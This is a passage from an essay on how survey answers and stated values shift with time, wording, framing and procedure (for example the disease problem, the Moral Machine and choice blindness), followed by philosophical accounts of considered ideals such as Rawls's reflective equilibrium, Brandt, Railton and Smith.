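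Many of these people may have been matching their choices to the odds, a habit that psychologists have found in a wide range of settings. It leads to more mistakes. If A has a 70% chance of being better, someone who always picks A is right 70% of the time, while someone who picks A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time is right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

But people may split their votes deliberately rather than at random. A respondent might spread her votes over four offices to reduce risk, as an investor spreads his money. In another of the eight experiments, people divided ten votes between two candidates in a single election, and someone who gave seven to A may have been showing how confident she was. She might well divide them the same way tomorrow. So these experiments show that many people don't just choose the likelier option, but are weaker evidence that the same people would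 answer an ordinary question differently a few minutes later.

There is better evidence that the instability depends on the respondent's state of mind. People who spent only two seconds on the comparison switched about half the time, as often as they would if they chose at random. The rate fell quickly with more time, then levelled off at about 22% after ten seconds. When Jenke and King imposed time limits at random, they found much the same pattern, so haste seems to cause some of the switching. People who said they were very preoccupied with worries about money, health or family switched 13 percentage points more often than people who weren't preoccupied at all.

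Jenke and King conclude that people have "clear preferences on many issues of the day" and express them with some randomness. Their experiments can't establish that people have clear preferences. They model a preference as a fixed fact about which option is better for the person, so they assume from the start that everyone has one. Most of their questions also concern invented candidates, such as a 52-year-old accountant. Respondents have no stored opinion of these candidates and have to construct a preference, so it is unsurprising that they sometimes construct a different one. Someone who hesitates between two such candidates may have no doubts about euthanasia.

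They repeated the exercise with a wider set of eleven survey questions. Almost nobody changed their answer about their gender. On a long question asking people to place themselves between 1 and 7 on environmental regulation, 53% gave a different answer the second time, though this presumably includes people who only moved from a 5 to a 6. If any move counts as a change, answers on the World Values Survey's ten-point scales would probably change often too, even if many of the moves were small.

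### What a 23% change rate can hide

The formula for Maria's chance of changing her answer about cars, 2p(1 − p), also shows how little we can learn from a change rate. It equals 0.23 when p is about 0.87, so we would see a 23% change rate if everybody had a usual answer and gave it about 87% of the time.

We would also see 23% of people switch if 54% never changed their answer and the other 46% tossed a coin each time, because half of the coin-tossers would switch. Nearly half the people in this population have nonattitudes, whereas everyone in the first population has a view and occasionally fails to report it.

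Suppose also that opinion is evenly split and that nobody truly changes their mind. In that case, even a third interview is no help. In both populations, 65.5% of people give the same answer three times, and every other sequence of answers is equally common too. Kiley and Vaisey's three interviews can therefore separate lasting changes from passing ones, but with evenly divided opinion they can't tell us whether the passing changes come from occasional slips or from people with no view. (With lopsided opinion, they could. If most people usually say yes, slips will produce more people with two yeses and a no than with two noes and a yes, while coin tosses will produce equal numbers of each.)

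A fourth interview separates the two populations:

| Answers in four interviews | Everyone gives their usual answer 87% of the time | 46% toss a coin and 54% never change |
|---|---|---|
| All four alike | 57% | 60% |
| Three alike and one different | 35% | 23% |
| Two of each | 8% | 17% |

Someone with a real view rarely misreports it twice in four interviews, so the people to look for are those who give each answer twice. Freeder and colleagues cite 2001 work by Jennifer Hill and Hanspeter Kriesi, who analysed panels with four interviews and got results closer to Converse's account than to the measurement-error one. Real populations are surely more mixed than either column, with some firm believers, some people who answer at random and many who, like Maria, lean one way.

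Some people without a view answer consistently rather than at random. They may agree with whatever an interviewer reads out or always choose the middle of the scale, so their answers would look stable however many times they were interviewed.

### Values and moral judgments

The evidence that general values are steadier than opinions about policies or candidates is weaker than one might expect, given that people are supposed to reason from their values to those opinions. Lechner and colleagues found correlations of 0.65 to 0.69 over a year for Schwartz's four broad groups of values. By the bell-curve calculation, this implies that a little over a quarter of people move to the other side of the average. Many of them will have started close to it, and some of the movement will be measurement error, so people's underlying values are probably steadier than that. Still, well-informed Americans'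 scores on the 25 economic questions were more stable over four years than these value scores were over one. Freeder and colleagues also cite evidence from Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder that people's general political predispositions are less stable than their views on specific policies.

Such comparisons are rough because longer scales give steadier scores and the studies covered different people and periods. But they offer little support for the idea that surveys find firm values underneath changeable opinions.

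Moral judgments about particular cases are not obviously firmer. Researchers gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, six dilemmas in which a character could sacrifice one person to save five. They rated on a seven-point scale whether the character should do so, then rated the same dilemmas again about a week later, with the characters' names changed. The average correlation between the first and second ratings was 0.66. On a typical dilemma, about half the participants changed their rating and 14% crossed the midpoint. Those who crossed moved by an average of 3.6 points, so they were not just wavering around the middle.

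These dilemmas are designed to be hard, but answers to other moral questionnaires are often about as changeable. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire asks people how far they agree with general moral statements. Correlations between two sittings have ranged from 0.68 to 0.82 in one set of results and from 0.46 to 0.75 in another.

Changing one's mind about a moral dilemma can be a good thing, for example when someone notices a consideration she had missed. To find out how often this happened, the researchers invited participants back for a third round and analyzed the answers of 241 of them. If people had changed their judgments for good reasons, most of the new judgments should have lasted. Instead, people who had changed a rating between the first two rounds were more likely to change it again, as we would expect if they had strayed from their usual view and then returned to it. People who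 scored higher on tests of reflective or open-minded thinking were about as likely to change their ratings as everyone else.

When the researchers asked people directly, about 16% said they had changed their mind about at least one dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it. These people accounted for fewer than one in five of the changes, and some of those may have had other causes. Self-reports are not very reliable here, since people may forget a passing thought or overstate how much they reflected. But all of this evidence suggests that most of the changes didn't come from reasoning.

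### Steady answers and reflection

A change of mind that comes from careful thought should usually last, at least until the person meets a new argument. Lasting changes are rare in the General Social Survey, and reasoning seems to explain few of the changed answers to the moral dilemmas. We should therefore not take a changed answer as a sign that someone has been thinking.

People can give steady answers with or without reflection, as with the nurse and the man who had never questioned his view of homosexuality. Many of Kiley and Vaisey's respondents had apparently settled their views on sex and gender by age 18, when most still lived with their parents. Those views are therefore more likely to have come from upbringing than from argument, although some teenagers argue with their parents about abortion and reach their own conclusions.

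The evidence about parties is more informative because it suggests that some people give steady answers by adopting their party's position. A voter who does this on pensions may have good reasons to trust her party, and relying on people who know more is often sensible. But she hasn't considered pensions herself, so her steady answer tells us little about what she would call a fair system after studying the matter.

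Unsteady answers are somewhat more informative. If a woman says yes to a question and then no a few minutes later, at most one of those answers can match her considered view. If we asked her many times, we might find that she says yes 70% of the time. But her considered view may still be no, because the consideration that leads her to say no may be the one she would find decisive if she thought it through, even though it comes to mind less often.

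## How wording, framing and procedure change stated values

Researchers can also ask the same person a different question. Suppose a woman rates divorce a 6, but would have rated it a 10 if the interviewer had asked about leaving a violent husband. The second question describes a different situation, so someone with completely settled views could give both answers.

Suppose a survey respondent is judging a proposed divorce law. She approves when she reads that 60 out of 100 couples who apply will stay together, but would have disapproved if she had read that 40 out of 100 will split up. The facts are the same either way, so this is a framing effect, a change in judgment caused by describing the same options differently. She would probably not give the wording as a reason for her judgment.

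A survey respondent might rate family stability above personal freedom, then put freedom first when the interviewer asks her to rank the two. This violates procedure invariance, the principle that equivalent ways of asking should produce the same order. Either one of the methods measures her values incorrectly, or she has no fixed order to report.

### When new words ask a new question

In the best-known wording experiment in survey research, interviewers for the General Social Survey have, since the mid-1980s, asked some randomly chosen respondents whether the United States spends too much, too little or about the right amount on "welfare". They ask others the same question about "assistance to the poor". Between 1984 and 1986, roughly a fifth to a quarter of the first group said "too little", compared with more than 60% of the second.

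Americans could answer the two questions differently and still know whether they want to help poor people, because the wordings referred to different things. "Welfare" usually meant cash payments to families with little work, while "assistance to the poor" could also cover school meals or job training. Tom Smith, who helped to run the survey, suggested that "welfare" also made people think of waste and bureaucracy. Hochschild's interviewee, who resented both the undeserving rich and "welfare cheats", could have given either answer sincerely. The experiment is a reason not to infer how much people value helping the poor from their opinion of a programme, since a researcher who had asked only about welfare might have thought that Americans cared little about the poor.

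Other changes of wording make little difference. In *It's not right but it's permitted*, O'Hara and colleagues (2010) had people rate actions in a series of moral stories, and varied whether the term they used was "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". The choice of term accounted for about 2% of the variation in ratings. These words don't mean the same thing, since an action can be wrong without anyone being to blame for it. Perhaps people took all four as a request for general approval or disapproval. If so, they are also likely to miss careful distinctions in a value survey.

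### When the list of answers is too short

In Inglehart's index of materialist and postmaterialist values, people choose the two most important goals for their country from a list of four. Maintaining order and fighting rising prices are the materialist goals, while giving people more say in government and protecting free speech are the postmaterialist ones. Anyone who chooses one of each counts as mixed.

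Karin, a hypothetical respondent, cares most about economic security. In 1980, prices are rising fast, so she chooses controlling prices and keeping order from the survey's list of goals, and counts as a materialist. By 1985, prices are steady but her factory may close. The list doesn't mention jobs, so she chooses order and, because nothing else fits better, more say in government. She now counts as mixed, although economic security matters to her as much as before.

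In 1991, the political scientists Harold Clarke and Nitish Dutt argued that postmaterialism had seemed to spread across western Europe in the 1980s partly because inflation had fallen while unemployment had risen. Clarke's later experiment with a jobs goal supported their suspicion that the postmaterialism index partly measures which economic problem is in the news.

Inglehart and his colleague Paul Abramson replied that they had always expected inflation to move the index in the short term. But inflation affects people of all ages in the same year, so it can't easily explain why younger generations chose postmaterialist goals more often than older ones in good years and bad, and continued to do so as they aged. Inglehart also had a longer version with twelve goals, including economic growth and a stable economy, which lets people like Karin choose goals that reflect their worries.

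Both sides have a point because they were making different comparisons. Clarke's is only a weak objection to comparing generations within one country, since they all face roughly the same inflation rate in any given year. It is much stronger against comparing countries, because their inflation and unemployment rates can differ widely.

The index also makes people rank goals, which creates a negative correlation between them. With two goals, putting one higher means putting the other lower, so the correlation between their ranks is −1. With ten goals, the average correlation is −1/9, or about −0.11, even if everyone ranks them at random. People who rate each goal separately can call all of them important, including both low prices and free speech. When Clive Bean and Elim Papadakis had Australians rate goals this way in the 1990s, materialist and postmaterialist goals didn't look like opposite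 ends of one scale.

Duane Alwin and Jon Krosnick compared ranking and rating in 1985, using questions about the qualities people find desirable in children. The two formats put the qualities in a similar order on average, but differed on which qualities went together. Ranking shows what people would put first if they had to, while rating shows whether they care about something at all, so neither is simply better. Schwartz's correction for people's average ratings removes some of this difference, because the corrected scores on the 21 portraits must add up to zero and nobody can score above their own average on everything.

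### Whom should the car save?

A forced choice can also suggest a value that most people reject. The Moral Machine website shows visitors a self-driving car that can't save everyone and asks whom it should kill. It has gathered about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Its designers concluded that people wanted cars to favour the young over the old and women over men, among other preferences.

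Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that the format was responsible. They put simplified versions of the choices to about 2,350 people in the United States and Britain. Of those who had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose women. In a separate group that could also choose to treat the lives of men and women equally, 97.9% did so. The 87.7% figure accurately describes what people would choose if equality were impossible, but almost nobody wants a car that prefers women.

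In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues defended the Moral Machine, pointing out that the first two options in the new version mentioned killing, while the third spoke only of treating people equally. One could just as accurately have described the third as killing "indiscriminately". When Bigman and Gray reworded it in a follow-up to say that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. But the follow-up also had different participants, which may explain some of the fall, and 92.6% of them still wanted cars to ignore gender.

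Awad and colleagues had also let Moral Machine users state their priorities directly, by moving a slider for each feature, and reported the results for 585,531 people. For gender and fitness, the most common position was the middle, which meant equal treatment. For age, most people clearly favoured the young, whereas about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants had wanted children and elderly people treated equally. The sliders may have encouraged users to favour the young, because each started at an estimate based on the user's earlier choices. Users who had favoured children in the dilemmas would have had to move the slider to say that age shouldn't matter.

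The methods therefore agree about gender but disagree about age. They also disagree about social status, since people favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but used the sliders to say that status should be ignored. Awad and colleagues suggest that the dilemma choices may reveal a bias that people would be unhappy to see put into practice. If so, the sliders are a better guide to people's ideals than the dilemmas, which better reflect their habits.

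### The same facts in different words

Framing experiments change how a choice is described but keep the facts fixed. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman devised the standard one in 1981. Participants read that a disease would kill 600 people unless the government acted. One group was told that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, and that the second had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that the second offered a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. Only 22% of them chose the first programme, although its outcome was the same in both descriptions.

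*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined results from 109 articles, with 49,564 participants, on how describing the same thing in positive or negative terms changes moral judgments. In experiments where each group saw only one version, the average difference between the groups' mean answers was 0.50 standard deviations (d = 0.50). If opinion follows a bell curve and half of people agree with a judgment under one description, a difference of this size means that about 69% agree under the other.

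The true average is probably smaller. Small studies with weak effects were rarer than expected, and many results only just reached statistical significance, which suggests that journals rejected weaker results or that researchers adjusted theirs to reach it. McDonald and colleagues estimated the missing results by adding hypothetical ones until the pattern was symmetrical. This reduced d to 0.22, equivalent to a shift from 50% to about 59%. The correction is rough because it assumes that a complete set of results would have been symmetrical.

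More than four-fifths of the results came from the disease problem or variants of it, in which people weigh certain outcomes against risky ones. Effects were nearly as large in scenarios with no lives at stake, but only 25 results came from these scenarios. The average is therefore better evidence about choices between risky rescue plans than about whether people's views on divorce would change if it were described differently.

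### How many people change their minds

Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, found the evidence less alarming. She reviewed studies that varied the wording of moral scenarios or, more often, their order. In one study, participants read two versions of a story in which a man lies about a car's defects to sell it, one with a stranger as the buyer and one with a friend. When the stranger version came first, 88% of participants thought that lying to the friend was worse. When the friend version came first, 66% did. Demaree-Cotton infers that 22% of people would have answered differently in the other order and 78% would not. Across the studies that found an effect, the average share of unchanged judgments was 80%.

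McDonald and colleagues rightly object that a difference between two groups doesn't show how many individuals would change their answers. It gives only the minimum, because people can change in both directions and cancel each other out. Figures of 88% and 66% are compatible with 22% of people changing their answers, but also with 46%, if 34% change one way and 12% the other.

Even so, the two sides disagree less about the size of the effect than about how much error is acceptable. A d of 0.50 implies a shift of 19 percentage points near the middle, so Demaree-Cotton's method would count 81% of judgments as unchanged. With the corrected d of 0.22, it would count 91%. Demaree-Cotton thinks that judgments with an 80% chance of staying the same when the framing changes may still be reliable enough to trust provisionally. McDonald and colleagues reply that a moral mistake can break up a family,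 so a much smaller chance of error may be unacceptable.

To count the people whose answers change with the framing, researchers have to show both versions to the same person. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this with four types of framing effect and concluded that their results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. But people who recognise a question may repeat their earlier answer to seem consistent, which hides the effect of the frame. Others will give a different answer for no particular reason, as many people did when they rated the same moral dilemmas twice, so a fair count has to subtract them.

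Another reply is that people respond sensibly to information in the wording. "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be, and "400 people will die" could mean that at least 400 will. On that reading, the certain programme is better in the first version. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018) argue more generally in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture* that researchers are too quick to call constructed preferences irrational, because they assume that the context contains no relevant information. A respondent could reasonably infer that an interviewer mentioned the deaths because they were important.

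### Philosophers and the disease problem

Framing effects also appear among philosophers, who should be less prone to them if the effects came from haste or inexperience. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. On versions of the disease problem and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 79% of the philosophers chose the risky programme when the outcomes were described as deaths, and 32% chose it when they were described as lives saved. The figures for the others were 83% and 43%.

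Half of the participants had to wait at least fifteen seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took nearly twice as long as the rest, but the framing effect was no smaller. Philosophers who claimed expertise on framing effects did no better. A minute's thought about an invented disease is a weak form of reflection, but the philosophers had been trained to spot this sort of inconsistency.

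Schwitzgebel and Cushman also have some evidence against the idea that people read "200" as "at least 200". Each person answered a second problem with the opposite wording. If the wording simply gave people information, it should have had the same effect in both problems. Instead, their second answers moved towards the answers given under the first wording. This shift could still have a sensible explanation, since someone who notices that the two problems are alike has a good reason to treat them alike.

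They also found order effects in cases about a runaway boxcar that will kill five people. Participants rated actions from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Diverting the boxcar so that it kills one person instead averaged 3.2 when this case came first, and 4.2 when it followed a case in which someone pushes or drops a man into the boxcar's path. That case averaged 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second. So the order moved the average rating for diverting the boxcar from slightly good to slightly bad, but pushing or dropping the man was rated bad in either order.

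Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and laypeople. In one scenario, a man can save five swimmers from a shark by luring it towards a fisherman. Laypeople agreed more readily that he should do so when the statement mentioned the five survivors rather than the dead fisherman, while the wording had no significant effect on the philosophers. But the philosophers' answers changed with the wording of a problem like Tversky and Kahneman's. Expertise may help with some frames and not others, although the evidence for an advantage in the shark case is not very strong.

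### Preferring each option to the other

Some methods of asking differ in neither words nor facts, yet yield opposite preferences. In the early 1970s, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied this with pairs of gambles like these:

- The safer gamble offers a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and a 1 in 36 chance of losing $1.
- The riskier gamble offers an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and a 25 in 36 chance of losing $1.50.

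In one pair of gambles, the safer one is worth $3.86 on average and the riskier one $3.85. Many people choose the safer gamble but ask for more money to sell the riskier one. In one experiment, 127 of 173 students did this every time they had chosen the safer gamble.

Suppose Leila prefers the safer gamble but values it at $4 and the riskier one at $6. If she acted on these judgments, she would pay $6 for the riskier gamble, swap it for the safer one and sell that for $4, ending up $2 poorer with no gamble. Her choice and her prices can't both express a single ranking, even if she considered each carefully. A common explanation is that people setting a price start from the largest prize and don't adjust far enough for the odds, whereas people choosing between gambles focus more on the odds.

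Landy, Lemli and colleagues found similar patterns in moral judgments in *Moral preference reversals* (2024). Across six studies, 719 participants judged a violent killing that saved many lives and an indirect killing that saved a few. An earlier account of the research, *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas* (2023), gives average ratings of how right each killing was. When people saw only one kind of case, killing one person directly to save 100 averaged 0.13, while killing one indirectly to save five averaged 1.32. When they saw both together, the direct killing averaged 0.59 and the indirect killing 0.50.

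The reversal is statistically significant, but the second difference is tiny, so seeing the cases side by side mostly removed a preference rather than producing the opposite one. A likely reason is that some features are hard to judge without a comparison, as Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues say of options in general in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (1999). Anyone can react to a violent killing on its own, but it is harder to feel how much better it is to save 100 people than five without seeing both numbers.

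The effect was larger when people had to fill in a missing number. One group chose which killing was more right and picked the direct killing that saved 100 in 60% of cases. Another group supplied the number of lives saved that would make the two equally right. Someone who wrote 20 implied that saving 100 would be more than enough. By this measure, people favoured the direct killing in 92% of cases. The difference appeared again among 134 students who did both kinds of task about two weeks apart. They favoured the direct killing in 86% of cases when supplying a number and 53% when choosing or rating.

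Asking people to fill in a number may not be neutral, though, because it encourages them to think that some number of lives would be enough. Someone who believes that no number could make a violent killing as acceptable as an indirect one has no obvious way to say so, and may write down 50 to continue the study. Part of the reversal could therefore come from people who reject the trade-off, rather than from people whose rate of exchange depends on the task.

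Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, studied the conflict between cancer treatments that save more patients and treatments that cause less suffering. This is closer to the conflicts doctors and health ministers face, and few people would refuse on principle to weigh survival against pain. Across three studies with 500 people, participants again gave more weight to survival when they had to supply a missing number than when they chose or rated treatments.

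Vazquez, Lemli and colleagues (2026), in *Noticing negligence or noticing numbers?*, tested whether people pay more attention to information because it is numerical. Participants judged how much punishment people deserved for careless acts, such as driving drunk. Sometimes the researchers gave the carelessness as a number ("drank eight beers") and described the harm in words, and sometimes they did the opposite. When participants supplied missing numbers, their answers mostly followed whichever feature was numerical. They gave more weight to the harm when making choices and to the carelessness when giving ratings. If people had a settled view of how much harm and carelessness should each count, it shouldn't matter much which one was given as a number.

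It isn't obvious whether researchers should trust judgments of options seen together or separately. Seeing options together lets people use information they would otherwise miss, but it can also make them care about a difference that would never bother them in real life. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, concludes that the experiments don't settle whether either method is reliable. World Values Survey respondents judge divorce, abortion and euthanasia one after another on the same card, which falls somewhere between the two methods. Their answer about euthanasia may depend partly on what they have just said about abortion.

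### Defending an opinion one never gave

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) reversed some of people's answers after they had given them. Participants rated their agreement with moral statements on a paper form attached to a clipboard. A trick in the form then replaced two of the statements with their opposites but left the ratings in place. Someone who had agreed that the government should be allowed to monitor email might now appear to have agreed that it should be forbidden. The researchers then asked participants to explain their answers.

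Most of the reversals went unnoticed, and 69% of participants missed at least one of the two. Just over half of the 160 participants argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, say that researchers have replicated this "choice blindness" in various areas, and that people can come to like an option more after mistaking it for their own choice.

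This looks worse for stated values than a framing effect does, because the answer reverses completely. But most people don't expect a survey to alter itself. When they see a rating in their own handwriting, they may trust it over their memory of a statement they read minutes earlier. They then look for reasons, as the researcher asks, and on Zaller and Feldman's model most people should easily find some for either side. The experiment shows that people can argue well for a view they didn't hold before, so a fluent explanation is poor evidence of conviction. It doesn't show that the 31% who noticed both changes had no real view, or that the rest would vote for their new position the following week.

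### Preferences that people discover

Some economists and marketing researchers think that such experiments test people too early. In 1979, Charles Plott, an economist at the California Institute of Technology, and David Grether tried to show that preference reversals came from weak incentives or other faults in the psychologists' experiments, but the reversals persisted. In 1996, Plott proposed the "discovered preference hypothesis", which holds that people facing an unfamiliar choice act on impulse, but with practice, incentives and feedback they come to behave as though they had consistent preferences all along. In the same year, Grether and James Cox reported that after several rounds of bidding in a market, people's prices for gambles mostly agreed with their choices.

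Itamar Simonson, a marketing researcher at Stanford University, argued in 2008 that people have some inherent preferences that stay hidden until they encounter something that suits them. Someone may have no opinion about how firm a pillow should be, choose "medium" because it is in the middle, and discover after a few nights that she likes a hard one. A researcher who studied only her first choice would correctly report that she had constructed it, but would miss her stable preference for hard pillows.

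The argument is persuasive for pillows and gambles because people can learn from a bad night or a lost bet. They get less of this feedback about their values. Parents can't raise the same family repeatedly to compare different mixtures of freedom and tradition. Philosophers have plenty of practice with moral dilemmas such as the runaway boxcar, but no outcome shows them that they judged wrongly, which may be why their experience helped so little in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study.

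People can test some of their values against experience. Those who have been through a divorce, or have looked after a parent for years, know things about those choices that others have to imagine. But experience can also change people, so a stable preference later doesn't prove that they already had it when they were first asked. If people who first gave very different answers came to agree after similar experiences, that would support the idea that they had discovered what they valued. If they settled on whatever they had happened to say first, it would look more like they had constructed a preference in the moment and then kept it.

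### Direction, strength and trade-offs

A comparison between countries may need to show only whether people are for or against something. Framing rarely changes which side people take when they start far from neutral, as with pushing a man in front of a boxcar, but it can when they are nearly neutral. Choice blindness suggests a more serious problem, but we would need to know how long the reversed opinions last before concluding that people don't lean either way.

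Framing distorts estimates of strength more, but not enough to explain the widest gaps. On divorce, Nigeria's 5% and Sweden's 79% are about 2.5 standard deviations apart if opinion follows a bell curve. The average published framing effect is a fifth of that gap, and the corrected one is less than a tenth. Using the same wording in both countries may also shift both results in the same direction, leaving the gap about the same. But an unlucky choice of words in one language could produce a difference as small as that between 50% and 59%.

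Answers about trade-offs change most easily. The postmaterialism index, the gambles, the sacrificial killings and the cancer treatments all ask people to give up some of one thing for another, and in each case the answer depends on the options or numbers shown. Someone can care deeply about both survival and suffering without having decided how many lives would justify how much pain, so these changes don't show that people are indifferent to what they are trading.

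Many value scores avoid the problem only because respondents never have to make a trade-off. Boris's corrected score puts tradition above his other values, but nobody asked him to give anything up for it. If his daughter wanted to marry outside the family's religion, he might find he had not yet decided how much he would sacrifice for tradition.

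## What a considered ideal is

Suppose Boris's daughter does want to marry outside the family's religion, and he spends a year working out what he thinks about it. He talks to her fiancé, his relatives and other parents who have faced the same choice. Whether the view he ends up with is his considered ideal depends on how he reflected.

An idealising procedure is a specified way of getting from a person's present views to considered ones. A view of what is good is the person's considered ideal, relative to that procedure, if the person would endorse it after following the procedure properly. We can leave out "relative to that procedure" only if the person would reach the same view by every sensible procedure. Most people never carry out anything like such a procedure, so most considered ideals are views that nobody has formed yet.

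### What a considered ideal is not

On the evening Boris's daughter tells him she plans a mixed marriage, he is certain it would be a disaster. His certainty isn't enough to make this a considered ideal, because it may owe a lot to shock and be gone by the weekend. A stable answer isn't enough either, because he may have said the same about mixed marriages for thirty years without thinking about them.

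A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes Harriet, who wants a co-worker to fail and wishes she didn't. Carlsmith asks why her wish should automatically win, given that both are just desires. Most of us would side with Harriet's wish. But the only reason Boris wishes he didn't mind the wedding may be that his colleagues would think him backward, and on reflection he might give up that wish and go on minding.

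A considered ideal is also different from a true moral belief. If there are moral truths, someone can miss them despite thinking carefully, or arrive at them by luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* cites the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who says that even a well-informed person who has reflected conscientiously may not be justified in holding the principles she reaches. So Boris and his daughter could have opposite considered ideals about marriage even if one of them is wrong.

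### Fitting judgments and principles together

The philosopher John Rawls described the best-known idealising procedure in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). It starts from what he called considered judgments, which people make when they know the relevant facts, are not upset or frightened, and have nothing to gain or lose from the answer. The teaching handout *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007) also excludes hesitant judgments and those that change over time.

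Boris is upset about the wedding and has a great deal at stake, so he has to begin with judgments about other people's families. He is sure that his neighbours were wrong to stop speaking to their son after he married, and that it is good for children to learn the prayers their great-grandparents knew. He then looks for a principle that explains both judgments. "Children owe it to their parents to keep up the family's traditions" fits the judgment about prayers, but it seems to excuse the neighbours. He must change either the principle or one of the judgments, and he repeats this until the principle and the judgments agree. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium.

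In the narrow version, Boris considers only principles close to what he already thinks. In the wide version, which Rawls preferred, he also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories, such as what sociologists know about how small religions survive. He can revise any judgment or principle, so his views could end up far from where they began. But Boris has the last word, and he rejects even an elegant principle if it leaves him unconvinced after he has thought it through.

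Some philosophers object to filtering the judgments at the start. One objection in the handout is that people may be better at detecting a serious wrong when they are outraged than when they are calm. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone on the far right who feels a faint pull towards equality. If he discards every judgment he isn't confident in, he loses the ones that might have changed his mind.

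### Exposing desires to facts and logic

Richard Brandt, another American philosopher, objected that Rawls had given no reason to think that people's firmly held judgments are credible. His own procedure, which he called "cognitive psychotherapy" in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), does not use moral judgments. A person repeatedly and vividly imagines the relevant facts and reasons about them correctly, without pressure from praise, blame or authority. Brandt considered a desire rational if it survived this process.

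Brandt's procedure gives Boris more information and has him reason logically and picture the facts vividly, but it doesn't change how his mind responds to them. His dislike of mixed marriages may come from an aunt who was miserable in one. If he keeps calling to mind the happy ones he knows, the dislike may fade, much as a fear of dogs can fade after enough friendly dogs. His love of the old prayers may survive everything he learns. The desires that remain count as considered ideals, even if no principle unites them.

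### Asking a fully informed adviser

In 1986, Peter Railton imagined a person getting advice from a better-informed version of himself. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) quotes Railton's formula that a person's good is what he would "want himself to want" if he looked at his present situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. The adviser knows how each life open to the person would go and what it would feel like.

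Railton asks what the adviser would want his actual self to want, rather than what the adviser would want for himself, because the two selves may differ too much. In one of Shemmer's examples, an adviser who has tasted many fine wines wants an expensive bottle, but knows that his less experienced self wouldn't enjoy it enough to justify the price. Boris's adviser may have learned to love arguing about theology with an unbelieving son-in-law, and still see that Boris would find it unbearable. So the procedure gives the adviser more knowledge, imagination and skill in choosing means to ends, but doesn't change the situation of the person being advised.

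Railton's formula concerns what is good for Boris himself. To find his ideals, we also have to ask what the adviser would want him to treat as good for his daughter and his congregation. Michael Smith's account in *The Moral Problem* (1994) needs less adapting because it concerns what people have reason to do. Smith's adviser has no false beliefs, knows every relevant truth, and has also made his desires coherent. Smith expected all such advisers to agree, but whether Boris has ideals is a separate question from whether different people's ideals converge.

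The adviser's information may not determine what he recommends. Shemmer imagines an adviser who undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require, and who then wants his ordinary self to convert too, which the ordinary self could reasonably refuse to do. Shemmer therefore proposes that the adviser may recommend only what he could in principle justify to the ordinary self, or to someone the ordinary self has good reason to trust.

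### The sceptical argument

The evidence that people construct many of their answers seems to threaten all these procedures. A sceptic could argue as follows:

1. People construct their answers to value questions when somebody asks.
2. So they have no value stored beforehand.
3. So reflection has nothing to discover.
4. So there are no considered ideals for a survey to reveal.

The opening premise is too sweeping, because people retrieve some of their answers. And even if Boris constructed his answer about mixed marriage, he may have built it from stored values. But let's grant the sceptic both points and suppose that Boris had no view about mixed marriage until his daughter came home with the news.

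Reflection could still have something to discover. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) mentions someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tasted it. He has no memory of liking pineapple, yet there is a fact about what would happen if he took a bite. Similarly, a considered ideal is a fact about where reflection would lead Boris from his present memories, attachments and habits of thought. The sceptic has shown at most that Boris can't find a finished ideal in his head, and Boris can still find out which one he would arrive at.

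Carlsmith makes a related point with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips!" in a slot that controls its choices. We can learn what Clippy values just by reading the slot. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such slot, just a tangle of beliefs, feelings and habits, and that this is the reason to use an idealising procedure at all. Theories like Railton's therefore start from the absence of stored values, so that absence alone can hardly refute them.

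The sceptic may still be right about surveys, because even if Boris has a considered ideal, the number he gives an interviewer after five seconds could be far from it.

### The same two arguments in either order

The reply assumes that reflection would lead to a single answer. Suppose Boris reads two essays. In one, a historian writes that the congregation survived two centuries of persecution because its families married each other, and argues that each generation holds the tradition in trust for the next. In the other, a woman whose parents boycotted her wedding argues that a tradition is worth keeping only if people are free to leave it.

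If Boris reads the historian first, he comes to think of himself as a trustee. The woman's essay then strikes him as a moving account of the sacrifice that duty can require, and he decides to ask his daughter to reconsider. If he reads the woman first, he decides that the tradition matters because of the people who freely live by it. The historian then seems to give him a reason to welcome his son-in-law, so that the grandchildren will want to come to services, and he blesses the marriage. In both cases he has read the same pages, has believed nothing false, has made no error of logic and is content with his conclusion.

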